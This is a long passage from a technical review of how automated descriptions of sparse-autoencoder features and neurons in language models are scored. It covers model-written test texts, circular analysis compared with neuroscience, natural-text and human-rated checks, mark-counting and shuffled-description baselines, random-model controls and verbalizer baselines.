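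The control texts are supposed to catch anything else that activates the feature, and sometimes they do. One of Puri and colleagues' features reacted strongly to the word "each" but also to many unrelated, general words. Words like that turn up in random controls, which lowered the feature's clarity score. But the controls would usually miss a second trigger that is rare in ordinary text. A feature that responds to both grief and maritime insurance, for example, could have a nearly perfect clarity score under the description "grief". Puri and colleagues acknowledge that high clarity doesn't guarantee that a feature responds to only one thing.

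Klayman and Ha's main argument is that positive testing is often a very good strategy under realistic conditions, and that psychologists had been too quick to call it a bias. It suits SAE features rather well, because a sparse feature is inactive on nearly all text, and a tester who tried random sentences would learn very little from most of them. But a long run of passes supports only the claim that text about grief activates the feature, while readers will usually take the description on the feature's page to mean that other text doesn't.

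### Training on the test

The last way for a description to pass is to be chosen because it does well on this kind of test. He and colleagues openly choose descriptions this way, and their training signal is very similar to their headline score.

The researchers first trained a model on Neuronpedia descriptions. The model then proposed six descriptions for each of several thousand new features. A language model wrote four short texts from each description, and the description's score was the feature's highest activation on any of the four. The top-scoring description became the preferred answer, and the rejected answer was usually one that scored at least 15 per cent lower. Preference training on these pairs made the model more likely to produce descriptions like the preferred ones. The researchers then repeated the process once, using the improved model to propose the descriptions.

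The headline score is generative accuracy, with ten written sentences per description. To prevent leakage, He and colleagues used a different prompt from the one in training. They also tested only features that the model had not seen. The model therefore could not have memorised descriptions that happened to do well, and the final score doesn't reuse the training texts. But in both training and the final test, a description does well if a language model can turn it into text that strongly activates the feature. An accurate description does this, but so can a list of trigger words or a description that covers only the case that activates the feature most strongly. If preference training taught the model to write more descriptions of those kinds, it would also write them for new features and raise the score there.

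There are signs that this happened to some extent. When He and colleagues raised the number of candidate descriptions per feature from two to six and then to ten, generative accuracy rose at each step, but the output score fell. The output score tests whether a judge can recognise the feature's effect on the model's writing. They attribute the fall to selection among more candidates, which favours descriptions with very high activations and so narrows the meaning. Compared with Neuronpedia's default descriptions for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, their model gained 24.5 points on generative accuracy and 19.0 on the comparison of activating and neutral sentences, but only 6.7 on the output score. This pattern would be expected if some of the gain reflected the test rather than better descriptions. It isn't conclusive, because the gains over GPT-5's descriptions were similar on all three measures,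 at roughly 4 to 6 points.

The "Hates" feature illustrates what the training rewards. The sentence written from He and colleagues' description of it lists three invented films, *The Dog Hates Mondays*, *She Hates Paris* and *Hates to Love You*. The feature's activation on this sentence was 12.44, more than four times the highest that Neuronpedia had recorded. He and colleagues take this as confirmation that their method has gone beyond the limits of the published data. The result shows that they found something the feature responds to. But hardly anyone writes sentences like that, and a very high activation on one is little evidence of whether the feature is also active on, for example, "hates" outside film titles.

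The best reason to think that He and colleagues' descriptions improved comes from a test outside this loop. Three people each read descriptions of 50 features and, for every feature, tried to pick the text that activated it over a similar text that didn't. They worked directly from the descriptions, with no test writer involved. Guessing would give 25 right answers. They averaged 31 with Neuronpedia's default descriptions, 40.67 with descriptions by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had no training on activations, and 43.67 with He and colleagues' descriptions. The advantage over Claude, the best untrained competitor, was therefore three features in 50.

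Han and colleagues' system is more circular in one respect, because it refines and scores each description on the same feature, although it uses new sentences for scoring. In one layer of Qwen3-4b, their descriptions had a generative accuracy of 0.23, compared with 0.12 for Neuronpedia's. Predictive accuracy, which is measured on existing text, was 0.65 for both.

### Circular analysis in neuroscience

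Neuroscientists had a similar argument about brain scans. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues criticised "double dipping", "the use of the same data for selection and selective analysis". A scan measures activity at up to about 100,000 points, so researchers often select the points that seem to respond to an experiment and analyse only those. Some points will seem to respond by chance. If the researchers use the same data for both steps, the chance patterns that got those points selected also count as evidence in the analysis.

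Kriegeskorte and colleagues demonstrated this with brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects while performing one of two tasks. They used all the data to select points whose activity differed between conditions. They then divided the data into halves, one to train a classifier and one to test it. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the task with over 90 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. The same procedure gave equivalent results on random numbers. When they selected the points using data independent of the test, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, the apparent information about the task disappeared, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75 per cent but remained significant. Of 134 brain-scan papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 42 per cent contained at least one analysis in which the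 selection was not independent of the test.

By their criterion, double dipping does damage when the final statistic depends on the selection criterion under the null hypothesis, that is, assuming there is no real effect. Otherwise, using the data twice is harmless. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, a later paper on research methods, also objects to the general claim that using data more than once invalidates an inference. In interpretability, then, the objection to a test has to be that a wrong description would have passed it, not merely that one language model wrote both the description and the test.

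Kriegeskorte and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of circular analysis. In a completely circular analysis, the assumptions determine the result and the data have no effect. In the much more common kind, the assumptions distort the result, but it still reflects the data. A generation test is of the second kind because the activations can always contradict the description. The closest match to double dipping would be writing six descriptions, testing each on four sentences, and reporting the best description's score on those same four sentences. Part of that score would be luck, a problem that He and colleagues avoided by scoring new features on new text.

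Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend independent data, which works for brain scans because the problem there is noise, and a chance pattern in one scan is unlikely to recur in the next. Independent data doesn't solve the problem for model-written tests. Activations don't have that kind of noise, since running the same text through the same model gives essentially the same number. The problem is that certain words and topics regularly occur together. Funeral words accompany grief in the snippets the explainer reads, in the sentences the test writer produces, and in any further sentences it is asked for. New text therefore has the same flaw, even though it is statistically independent.

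*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) describes a kind of circularity closer to this one, in which researchers present existing knowledge as new discovery. It estimates that the problem has affected more than three thousand studies in that field over a decade. It proposes building what is already known into a benchmark model and testing whether the new hypothesis explains anything more. Language models are already known to have many features for particular words, so the benchmark for a grief feature would be a detector of funeral words. Grief would then have to explain activations that the detector could not.

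## Do feature descriptions hold up on text that people wrote?

People who write natural text haven't seen the feature's description. If a feature described as "grief" is active on their letters and news reports about grief, that can't be because a language model filled the texts with the description's own words. Researchers have tested descriptions on natural text since at least 2023, and many descriptions did poorly. But tests on natural text miss some mistakes that tests on model-written text catch, and a language model often decides which texts fit the description.

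### The same descriptions on written text and on the Pile

Puri and colleagues scored the same descriptions on text written by a language model and on text written by people. They drew 1,000 features at random from one layer of each model or SAE, including the neurons of Gemma 2 2B and two SAEs trained on that model. GPT-4o mini wrote the texts for the clarity score, which compares them with random texts. It also rated the sentences from the Pile used to calculate responsiveness and purity.

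| Features | Source of the descriptions | Clarity (model-written text) | Responsiveness (Pile) | Purity (Pile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | The researchers' own pipeline | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| SAE with 16,000 features | The researchers' own pipeline | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| SAE with 65,000 features | The researchers' own pipeline | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| SAE with 16,000 features | Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
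| SAE with 65,000 features | Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

Clarity is lower than responsiveness in every row, although both scores use the same formula. If model-written tests were simply too easy, clarity should make the descriptions look best of the three scores.

Part of this gap probably comes from how the researchers chose the Pile sentences. For each feature, the judge rated the 50 sentences with the strongest activations and 450 from lower in the range. For example, the feature for having something "under one's belt" has the description "belt". Suppose the 50 strongest sentences all contain the idiom, and one in a thousand of the remaining sentences in the Pile mentions an ordinary belt. The chance that the other 450 include even one ordinary belt is about 36 per cent. The judge would therefore accept the 50 idioms and reject nearly everything else, and "belt" would get a responsiveness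 close to 1, even if ordinary belts were far more common in the Pile than the idiom. Natural text chosen by activation is good evidence about what activates a feature, but it can easily miss texts that should activate it and don't.

Natural text can also lack the concept a feature responds to. Puri and colleagues split the Pile into sentences, which removed the line breaks that some features respond to. Their explainer received unrelated sentences for one such feature and described the feature as "Mathematical expressions and significant numerical values".

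### Neurons and SAE features

The SAE with 16,000 features has lower clarity than the neurons but higher responsiveness and purity. SAEs are designed to produce features with fewer unrelated triggers, which should mean fewer unrelated texts among each feature's strongest activations and therefore higher purity. Puri and colleagues attribute the lower clarity to SAE features being narrow. A description can get the general subject right but omit a condition that the feature depends on, and then sentences written from that description won't activate the feature.

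The researchers found a cluster of SAE features with low clarity but moderate or high scores on the Pile. One feature's description referred to the token "self" in object-oriented programming. It scored 0.93 for responsiveness and 0.81 for purity, but the feature was inactive on some uses of "self", and the description did not say which. Increasing the number of features from 16,000 to 65,000 makes each one narrower still, and clarity fell by 0.11 for the researchers' descriptions and 0.14 for Neuronpedia's, while purity fell by only 0.03 and 0.04.

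Some of the neurons' advantage may arise because they are active on most text. A general difference between a language model's prose and the Pile could shift their activations and raise clarity regardless of the description, while a sparse feature would usually stay inactive on both. The averages can't separate this effect from the effect of better descriptions.

### Why the best simulation scores did not help

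Puri and colleagues tested neuron descriptions for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that Dami Choi and colleagues had published in 2024. Choi's team had fine-tuned their explainer on the descriptions with the highest simulation scores, which measure how well a judge can predict a feature's activations from its description. The neurons with the top 10 per cent of simulation scores had only marginally higher clarity and responsiveness than the full sample, and their purity was lower. This suggests that the simulation score does not measure a description's overall quality.

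For example, one neuron's description was about names such as "Bryson", "Bryony" and "Brianna", and its simulation score was 0.77. Similar names do activate the neuron, so clarity and responsiveness were good. But the neuron also responds to the word "is" in certain contexts and to some patterns in computer code, so purity was close to zero. A precise description of one trigger can predict a neuron's activations very well in a handful of texts and still miss its other triggers.

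Puri and colleagues blame the fine-tuning, which rewarded a measure closer to clarity than to purity. The fine-tuning would also help explain why clarity hardly rose in the top tenth, because it had already pushed every description in the set in the same direction. The corpus may also matter. Choi and colleagues used chat logs and web pages, and a neuron with several triggers may fire on different ones in the Pile.

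The descriptions from Puri and colleagues' pipeline had slightly lower clarity than Choi's and much higher responsiveness and purity. But Puri and colleagues had adjusted their explainer's prompts based on FADE's results for earlier descriptions. Some of their descriptions' advantage on FADE may therefore come from tuning the prompts to the test, even though people wrote most of the test text.

### GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL

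An earlier test by Huang and colleagues gave much starker results. It used descriptions of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, which Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had generated with GPT-4 in 2023. Roughly 1,700 neurons, the top 0.6 per cent, had descriptions with simulation scores of at least 0.8, and Huang and colleagues tested 300 of these.

Their observational test used both model-written and natural text. To find texts that fit a description but leave the neuron inactive, they asked GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fit and to write a sentence around each. To find texts that activate the neuron but don't fit, they searched a large corpus for strings that activated it and asked GPT-3.5 whether each fitted the description. They checked the results by hand. More than 95 per cent of the sentences were valid, and they removed the rest along with ambiguous ones. For descriptions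 about spelling, they used a short program instead, because GPT-3.5 has no direct access to the letters inside a token.

On average, 36 per cent of the strings that fitted a description failed to activate the neuron. Of the strings that did activate it, half did not fit. The F1 score, which combines the two success rates of 0.64 and 0.50, averaged 0.56, compared with 0 when the researchers paired neurons with random descriptions. GPT-4's descriptions therefore contained real information, but they were a long way from saying when a neuron would activate. A higher simulation score was no help in picking the better ones, since its correlation with F1 was −0.1. (All 300 neurons had high simulation scores, which makes a strong correlation less likely.)

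A neuron described as "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in "every Wednesday evening", but Huang and colleagues found that it also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and that the days it missed did not follow "on". Another neuron was described as "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". When they replaced "negligible" with "drastic" in a sentence about a pandemic's impact on the economy, and made similar changes to other sentences, the neuron activated about as strongly as before. Sentences written from the description would never have revealed this, because they would all have been about small changes. The researchers read 100 descriptions with errors of this kind and found at least six that involved opposites. In most of the others, the neuron responded to a coherent concept unrelated to the description.

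Their intervention test checked whether the descriptions could be used to find neurons that the model uses. For concepts such as numbers, verbs and places, they wrote tasks that GPT-2 XL always got right, such as completing "The capital of Canada is". They copied the values of a group of neurons from one run into another and counted how often the answer changed accordingly. Neurons chosen by the scores of their descriptions changed the answer about as often as randomly chosen neurons on most tasks, with numbers the only exception. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the concept in the test sentences changed it far more often. In the first layer, the best 20 per cent of these neurons accounted for 80 per cent of the effect.

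So the model did have neurons that mattered for these concepts, and GPT-4's descriptions were a poor guide to them. But Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer, so part of the problem is using neurons as the unit of study. Their error rates come from a 2023 explainer and a 2019 model, so they aren't estimates for current SAE features. Their finding about simulation scores has held up better, since Puri and colleagues found much the same thing two years later with a different model and explainer.

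### Who decides what fits

Text that people wrote doesn't depend on the feature description, but a judge must still decide which texts match a description such as "grief". In FADE, GPT-4o mini does this after being given the description, and in Huang and colleagues' corpus search, GPT-3.5 did it. If the judge interprets a vague description generously, the texts that activate the feature will seem to fit, no matter who wrote them.

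Puri and colleagues checked how far the ratings depend on the judge by comparing several models with GPT-4o. GPT-4o mini gave the same rating to 93 per cent of the texts that GPT-4o rated as not expressing the concept and to 79 per cent of those it rated as clearly expressing it. The two models agreed on only 45 per cent of the partial cases. FADE sensibly discards partial cases, but which texts it discards would depend on the judge. These figures measure only agreement with GPT-4o, so if both models accept an idiom as an example of "belt", that counts as a success.

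The detection score handles this better because the feature's activation determines the right answer, and a judge that misreads the description usually lowers the score.

Tian and colleagues still used a language model to write the test texts, but gave it 15 activating texts instead of a description. In early trials, they had also included an automated description, which made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. From the samples, they judged that the descriptions were sometimes too general and imprecise.

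### What human judgement adds

When a feature stays inactive on a new text, either the feature has missed something or the writer has produced a bad example. To distinguish these cases, Tian and colleagues showed human raters several texts that activated a feature, then asked how closely one more text resembled them, without revealing its source. Of the 102 texts rated, 62 were model-written texts that had failed to activate the feature, 24 were real activating texts and 16 were written for some other feature. The raters called 79 per cent of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the activating ones, compared with 83 per cent of the real activating texts. They rated all 16 texts for other features as unrelated or only weakly related. The 4-point gap could easily be chance in a sample this small, and bad writing is unlikely to explain most of the failures.

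Other studies have checked the automated scores against people's ratings. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions matched particular texts, 700 in all, on a scale from "not related" to a full account of the active tokens. They then compared each description's average rating with its automated scores. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the descriptions in the same order, was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Two scores that need less compute reached only 0.34 and 0.32. None of the five was a generation score, so the study doesn't show whether model-written tests rank descriptions as people do.

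Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a generation test, and they also had six graduate students rate descriptions of 100 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B. The students rated how well each description captured what activates the feature and how the feature changes the model's output. Descriptions written from activating texts did better on activation, those written from promoted words did better on output, and those that used all the evidence did best on both. This broadly matches the automated results. But the researchers warn that the descriptions written from activating texts may have had an advantage, because the students compared them with the same data that the explainer had used. With that data, the students could judge whether the explainer had summarised its evidence fairly, but not whether the descriptions hold for other text.

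People can also take a test that involves no description. In the intruder test of *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), a person has to find the text that doesn't belong with the others. People averaged 65 per cent accuracy on 56 features, where guessing would give 20 per cent. Language models' scores on the same test had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. A good score can't come from clever wording. It shows that the feature's activating texts have something recognisable in common, but someone still has to describe it correctly.

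### What human labels cost

These samples are small because rating sentences by hand takes so long. Rating 500 sentences for each of 1,000 features, as Puri and colleagues did with GPT-4o mini, takes half a million ratings. At ten seconds each, one person would need about 1,400 hours, or 35 working weeks. By the researchers' estimates, feeding those sentences to GPT-4o mini costs about $3.

The amount of labeling required also affects which mistakes people look for. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that crowdsourced studies have usually measured only whether the inputs that activate a neuron fit its description, because people then need to label only those inputs. To test whether inputs that fit the description activate the neuron, they would have to search through many inputs that don't contain the concept. If one text in a thousand is about grief, a rater has to read about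 a thousand to find one.

Better sampling can considerably reduce the cost of human labelling. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), a study of vision models, cut the cost about 30-fold compared with uniform sampling by choosing the most informative inputs to label and correcting for the uneven sampling afterwards. Combining several people's ratings with a statistical method then reduced the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* suggests another compromise, in which people label the activating inputs and a generative model supplies examples that ought to activate the neuron. This directs human effort to the unexpected inputs that activate a feature, where model-written text is weakest. Huang and colleagues divided their test in the same way, but used GPT-3.5 instead of people.

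### Where people make the same assumptions

Human labels, though independent of any particular language model, still depend on the description. People read words such as "belt" or "grief" with much the same associations as the models that learned from human writing.

Boggust and colleagues asked 24 AI practitioners to write examples from feature descriptions. One feature activated on variants of the phrase "expected to", and its description added that the phrase indicates anticipation or prediction. A participant asked to write a near miss mentioned the words "expected to" without anticipating anything, and the feature activated strongly. Another participant read a description of times in the "p.m." format as meaning any time in the evening and left out "p.m.", which the feature needed. Both participants made sensible inferences about meaning while the network was responding to the wording,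 and a language model could easily have written the same sentences.

Having a person write the descriptions may not help much either. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions by a human scored about as well as those by Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Even if every label is correct, a feature that tracks only funeral words can pass as a grief feature, because those words accompany grief in natural text too. Exposing the mistake requires texts that contain either the words or the emotion but not both, and those may be rare in any corpus.

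### Human and generated examples of one concept

Researchers could measure how model-written text affects a score by having people and a language model write examples from the same feature descriptions, then comparing the activations. No such comparison seems to have been published for language-model features. FADE comes close, but its natural and model-written texts differ in how the researchers chose and labelled them as well as in who wrote them.

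Participants in a study by Boggust and colleagues wrote 425 matching phrases and 143 near misses for 12 GPT-2 features. The researchers report clarity on model-written text only for other, randomly sampled features, so they don't compare human-written and model-written text on the same features. They also chose the 12 features because their descriptions were accurate, so a good result on the human phrases would be weak evidence that descriptions hold up in general.

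Researchers in computer vision have compared generated and real inputs more closely. *CoSy* (2024) applied the generation test to vision models, using pictures generated from a neuron's description, with natural images as controls. Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, then tested whether generated pictures can replace real ones. They collected 3,860 real images of 41 concepts, such as "striped", "leather" and "guitarist", and had three image generators produce 200 pictures of each concept. For each concept, they built one direction in an image classifier's activations from the real images and another from the generated ones, each time subtracting the average for unrelated images. They did this with four classifiers.

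A cosine similarity of 1 would mean the two directions were identical, and a value near 0 would mean they were unrelated. The averages for the three generators were 0.54, 0.54 and 0.59, but the values varied widely by concept, from 0.70 to 0.82 for "guitarist" and from 0.16 to 0.31 for "cast iron". Generated images of the same concept were also more alike than real ones, averaging between 0.86 and 0.91 on a separate measure of image similarity, compared with 0.74 for the real images. The prompts probably contributed to this, because they specified that the concept should dominate the image or appear clearly with few distractions. Text prompts that require an unambiguous match carry the same risk.

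The difference also affected the explanations. Astolfi and colleagues measured how much each concept contributed to a classifier's decision, such as grass to the label "golf ball", and then had an image model edit the concept out of the photographs. The measured contribution fell by an average of 0.031 with directions built from real images, but by only 0.013 to 0.016, about half as much, with directions built from generated images. Two collections of real photographs from different sources would probably show some mismatch too, and the size of the gap for images can't be used as an estimate for text.

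## Can the tests be passed without the description or the trained model?

Natural text keeps the test writer's assumptions out of a test, but a description can still score well for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. One way to check for this is to remove what the score should measure and run the test again. A detection score that measures the quality of a description should fall to chance when the judge receives another feature's description, and one that measures what a model has learned should fall to chance when the model is untrained. The score that remains is a *null baseline*.

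Suppose a judge scores 0.84 on a fuzzing test where guessing would give 0.5, and a rule that ignores the description scores 0.90 on the same snippets. The judge may still have reached 0.84 by reading the description carefully, but the score isn't proof of this, because a judge with a useless description could have done as well. A high baseline weakens the evidence from a score, but it doesn't show that the description is wrong.

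The claim determines what a baseline should remove. If the claim is that a direction represents an emotion, one baseline is a static word vector, which represents a word without its context. A model with random parameters is a baseline for claims about what a model learned in training.

### Counting the marks

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) applied this idea to fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for features of GPT-2 small. In a typical run, the judge saw 20 snippets that activated the feature and five that didn't, each with some tokens marked, and decided whether the marked tokens fitted the description. Chen scored rules that use only the marks and ignore the description and the words.

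The marks reveal the answer because the software places them differently on the two kinds of snippet. In an activating snippet, it marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 times the snippet's highest. The other snippets have no active tokens, so it marks n random tokens in each, where n is the average number of active tokens in the activating snippets, rounded up. But many active tokens fall below the 0.3 threshold, so the snippets that don't activate the feature usually have more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9.

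For example, suppose a grief feature has an activation of 20 on "mourning", 4 on "widow" and 2 on "husband" in one snippet. The threshold is 6, so only "mourning" gets a mark. If the other activating snippets also have three active tokens each, every non-activating snippet gets three marks. Someone can then do well on the test by counting marks, without knowing that it concerns grief.

Chen's rule answers "no" if a snippet has exactly n marks and "yes" otherwise. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of activating snippets that get a "yes" and the share of non-activating snippets that get a "no". Over 1,001 runs on 500 randomly chosen features, the rule's balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language-model judges. For one feature, every activating snippet had one mark and every other snippet had two, so counting marks gave the right answer for all 25 snippets.

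This comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges, because the rule uses n, which the software calculates from the feature's activations and doesn't show to the judges. Chen therefore tried three rules that use only the unlabelled marks. Answering "yes" when a snippet has fewer marks than the most heavily marked snippet in the run scored 0.905. Answering "yes" when the marks form one unbroken stretch scored 0.924. The third rule scored 0.173, far worse than guessing.

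The results varied so much that picking the best rules afterwards could have made counting look better than it was. Chen fixed the two successful rules in advance and tested them on 500 new features, where they scored 0.902 and 0.913, compared with 0.844 for the judges. The evidence from Gemma 2 2B is weaker because it comes from only 27 runs. There, the first of these rules scored 0.837 and the judges scored 0.794, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rule about unbroken stretches did worse than the judges.

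Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen rebuilt them with a version of the scoring software that the site uses. That version reproduced the stored order of the snippets in all 2,030 runs Chen examined, which is good evidence that the reconstruction is right. The current version of delphi, the open-source package that implements Paulo and colleagues' scores, has a similar problem. By default, it marks the same position in every non-activating snippet, while only 4.3 per cent of activating snippets have a mark there. A rule that checks only this position scores 0.978.

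### What the marks can and cannot explain

Chen proves a limit on how well any rule of this kind can do. Let TV be the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two kinds of snippet in the probability of any set of mark patterns. The balanced accuracy of a rule that uses only the marks is then at most

½ × (1 + TV)

If activating and non-activating snippets have the same distribution of marks, the total variation distance (TV) is 0 and no such rule can score above 0.5. A score of 0.969 implies a TV of at least 0.938, so the two distributions hardly overlapped.

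A solver can sometimes tell the two kinds of snippet apart by counting marks, even when both kinds have the same average number. In the intruder test of *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, the text that doesn't belong gets the average number of marks in the activating texts, rounded down. If the four activating texts have one, one, three and three marks, the intruder is the only text with two.

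These results don't show that the judges were counting, so Chen tested this by giving each non-activating snippet the marks of an activating snippet of the same length. The counting rule's score fell from 0.969 to 0.499. The score of Llama 3.1 70B, which Chen ran as a judge on both versions, changed by only 0.001, so it evidently came from reading the snippets.

Another cue, a mark on the middle token, did seem to affect one judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Neuronpedia centers most of its GPT-2 snippets on the token with the strongest activation, so the middle token is usually marked in activating snippets. Gemini accepted activating snippets 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no mark. Some of these snippets may have been harder, but Llama 3.1 70B accepted the same snippets only 3.6 points less often, a difference that could be due to chance.

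### Real and shuffled descriptions

Centring the snippets is also a problem for simulation, where the judge predicts the activation on every token. The strongest activation was on the middle token in 91 per cent of the activating snippets. Predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for the rest gave an average correlation of 0.732 with the real activations. Chen's main judge for this test was Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Jev reached only 0.478 when given the descriptions.

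Chen then built a fairer test from web text for 49 of the features. Each feature had about ten windows of 64 tokens, half containing an activating token at a random position and half chosen at random. Predicting the middle token now gave a correlation of 0.003. Jev reached 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with *shuffled* ones, where each feature was paired with another feature's description. An open model, Llama 3.1 8B, reached 0.194 and 0.019. The descriptions therefore contain information about the features that a judge can use.

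Chen found that losing the centring cue did not explain the fall from 0.478 to 0.331. When Chen varied the length of the windows and their centring separately, using 17 tokens instead of 64 raised Jev's score by 0.084, while centring lowered it by less than 0.01. A rule could have exploited the cue, but Jev apparently didn't.

OpenAI's files for GPT-4's 2023 descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL also contain a leak, because they list the five most strongly activating texts for each neuron first. For 400 neurons, predicting activity throughout those five texts and nowhere else gave an average correlation of 0.227, higher than the 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. GPT-4, the judge, could not have used this leak because it made its predictions without seeing the order of the texts.

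Most users of these scores need them to rank features correctly. Jev's scores on the stored snippets had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on the new windows, and 0.51 with the scores of the rule that always predicts the middle token. By a criterion that Chen had fixed in advance, these correlations did not show that the cue had distorted the ranking. The criterion may not be very sensitive, though. When Chen deliberately added a cue to real data, the scores rose but the order of the features hardly changed, so there was no distortion for the criterion to detect. It therefore remains open whether published rankings are right. Chen concludes that they have not been shown to be wrong, but that the level of a score is weak evidence about the description.

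Shuffled descriptions are also an easy control to beat. Replacing "grief" with "closing brackets" shows whether the judge uses the description at all, but it can't show whether "grief" is a better description than "funeral words". Huang and colleagues' random descriptions, which had an F1 score of 0, have the same limitation. A stronger control would replace each description with a plausible alternative.

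A shuffled control would nevertheless be useful for generation tests, which Chen did not examine. It could identify a storytelling feature mistaken for a grief feature because of its score on FADE's clarity measure. If the test writer based its stories on another feature's description, such as "school reunions", the storytelling feature would still score well against the same sentences from the Pile, which would show that the score had little to do with grief.

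### Models that have learned nothing

A description that passes all these controls may still be about something the model never had to learn. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on Pythia models with random parameters. Pythia is a family of open transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and they used sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

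They compared the trained models with three kinds of random model. The first was Pythia before any training. In the second, they replaced all the trained parameters with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In the third, they kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input and output) and randomised everything else. They trained a new SAE on each layer they studied, sampled 100 features from it, and used Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and judge.

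Trained and random models often had similar fuzzing scores, particularly among the larger models, and detection scores showed much the same pattern. In the smallest models, the random versions did relatively worse. This fits an earlier finding by Trenton Bricken and colleagues that automated scores could distinguish trained one-layer transformers from random ones.

Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which scores did fall to roughly chance. They replaced every token's embedding in the trained model with new random numbers each time the token appeared. The word "papers" therefore had a different vector in every sentence, and that vector carried no information about which word it was.

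This control suggests why random models do so well. A random network still receives the same vector whenever a given word appears, and some trace of that vector survives in every layer, where the SAE can find it and turn it into a feature. In an untrained Pythia 6.9B, one feature was active on the word "papers", whether the text concerned academic papers, abrasive papers or a driver's documents. Other random versions of the model had features for "small" and "tasks". It is easy for the explainer to describe such features and for the judge to recognise the words.

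The control also helps check for the problem that Chen found. If Llama 3.1 70B had got its fuzzing scores by exploiting patterns in the marks, it could probably have done the same on the control, because the software places marks without regard to meaning. But the control examples that Heap and colleagues published have scores such as 0.503, 0.497 and 0.532, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

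The "papers" feature does respond to the word, so a description that says so is correct and should get a high fuzzing score. It would be a mistake to infer from that score that the model has learned a concept. Heap and colleagues note that their results don't mean SAEs on trained models fail to find meaningful features, only that a high average score can't establish that they have.

Their data show a difference between trained and random models that does not appear in the average scores. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using entropy, which is zero if all the activity is on a single token. Entropy rose in later layers of trained models but generally stayed low in random models. Features active on many different tokens generally had poor descriptions in random models, but some had good descriptions in the trained model, as one would expect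 if the model had learned something that connects the tokens.

Individual cases can be hard to judge. The explainer described one feature in layer 16 of the trained 6.9B model partly as "death, mourning, and memorials", and the feature's fuzzing score was 0.867. Its example texts include funeral homes in Louisiana, the funeral service for George H. W. Bush and the "Funeral of Burton Barber". A random model could well have a feature for the token "funeral", and an explainer that saw these texts might give it the same description. A high fuzzing score for that description would not show whether the feature responded to the broader subject or only to the token.

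### Random directions in a trained model

Researchers can also keep the trained language model and randomise part of the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while holding some components at or near their random starting values. In one version, they fixed the features' directions, so training could affect only which inputs activated each feature. In another, they fixed the weights that determine when a feature responds, apart from its threshold. In a third, they let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity to the starting direction at 0.8 or above.

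These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of whether individual features track known concepts, they scored 0.69 and the trained SAEs scored 0.72. On a test of targeted changes to the model's answers, they scored 0.73 and the trained SAEs scored 0.72. If learning the right directions were essential to a good score, the gaps should have been much larger.

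However, the version that lets directions move is only loosely random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction orthogonal to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. This leaves plenty of room to learn. In the other versions, training also adjusts part of the SAE to the model's activations. The experiments therefore show that SAEs can score well without freely learned directions, but they don't show that meaningless features score well.

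Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, so they could check what an SAE had found. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, four types of SAE each accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, almost all of them the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. An SAE can evidently reproduce a model's activations quite well while getting most of the underlying directions wrong.

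### When the input text is enough

Some methods skip features and have a language model, called a verbalizer, put activations into words directly. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) asked whether a verbalizer's answers contain anything a reader could not work out from the subject model's input.

They tested two methods. Patchscopes takes the activations at one token in the subject model and inserts them into the verbalizer while it processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is". Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbalizer to answer questions about the activations at all the input tokens. Earlier work had evaluated both methods on factual questions in six categories, including a country's currency, an athlete's sport and the constellation that contains a star. For example, the subject model reads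 a text that mentions the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency.

The baseline was an ordinary copy of the same model, which received the text and the question but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy was 0.64 for LIT, 0.38 for Patchscopes and 0.64 for the baseline. With Ministral 8B, the averages were 0.61, 0.27 and 0.68. Patchscopes did worst even though Li and colleagues followed the usual practice of inserting the activations at every layer in turn and accepting a correct answer from any of them.

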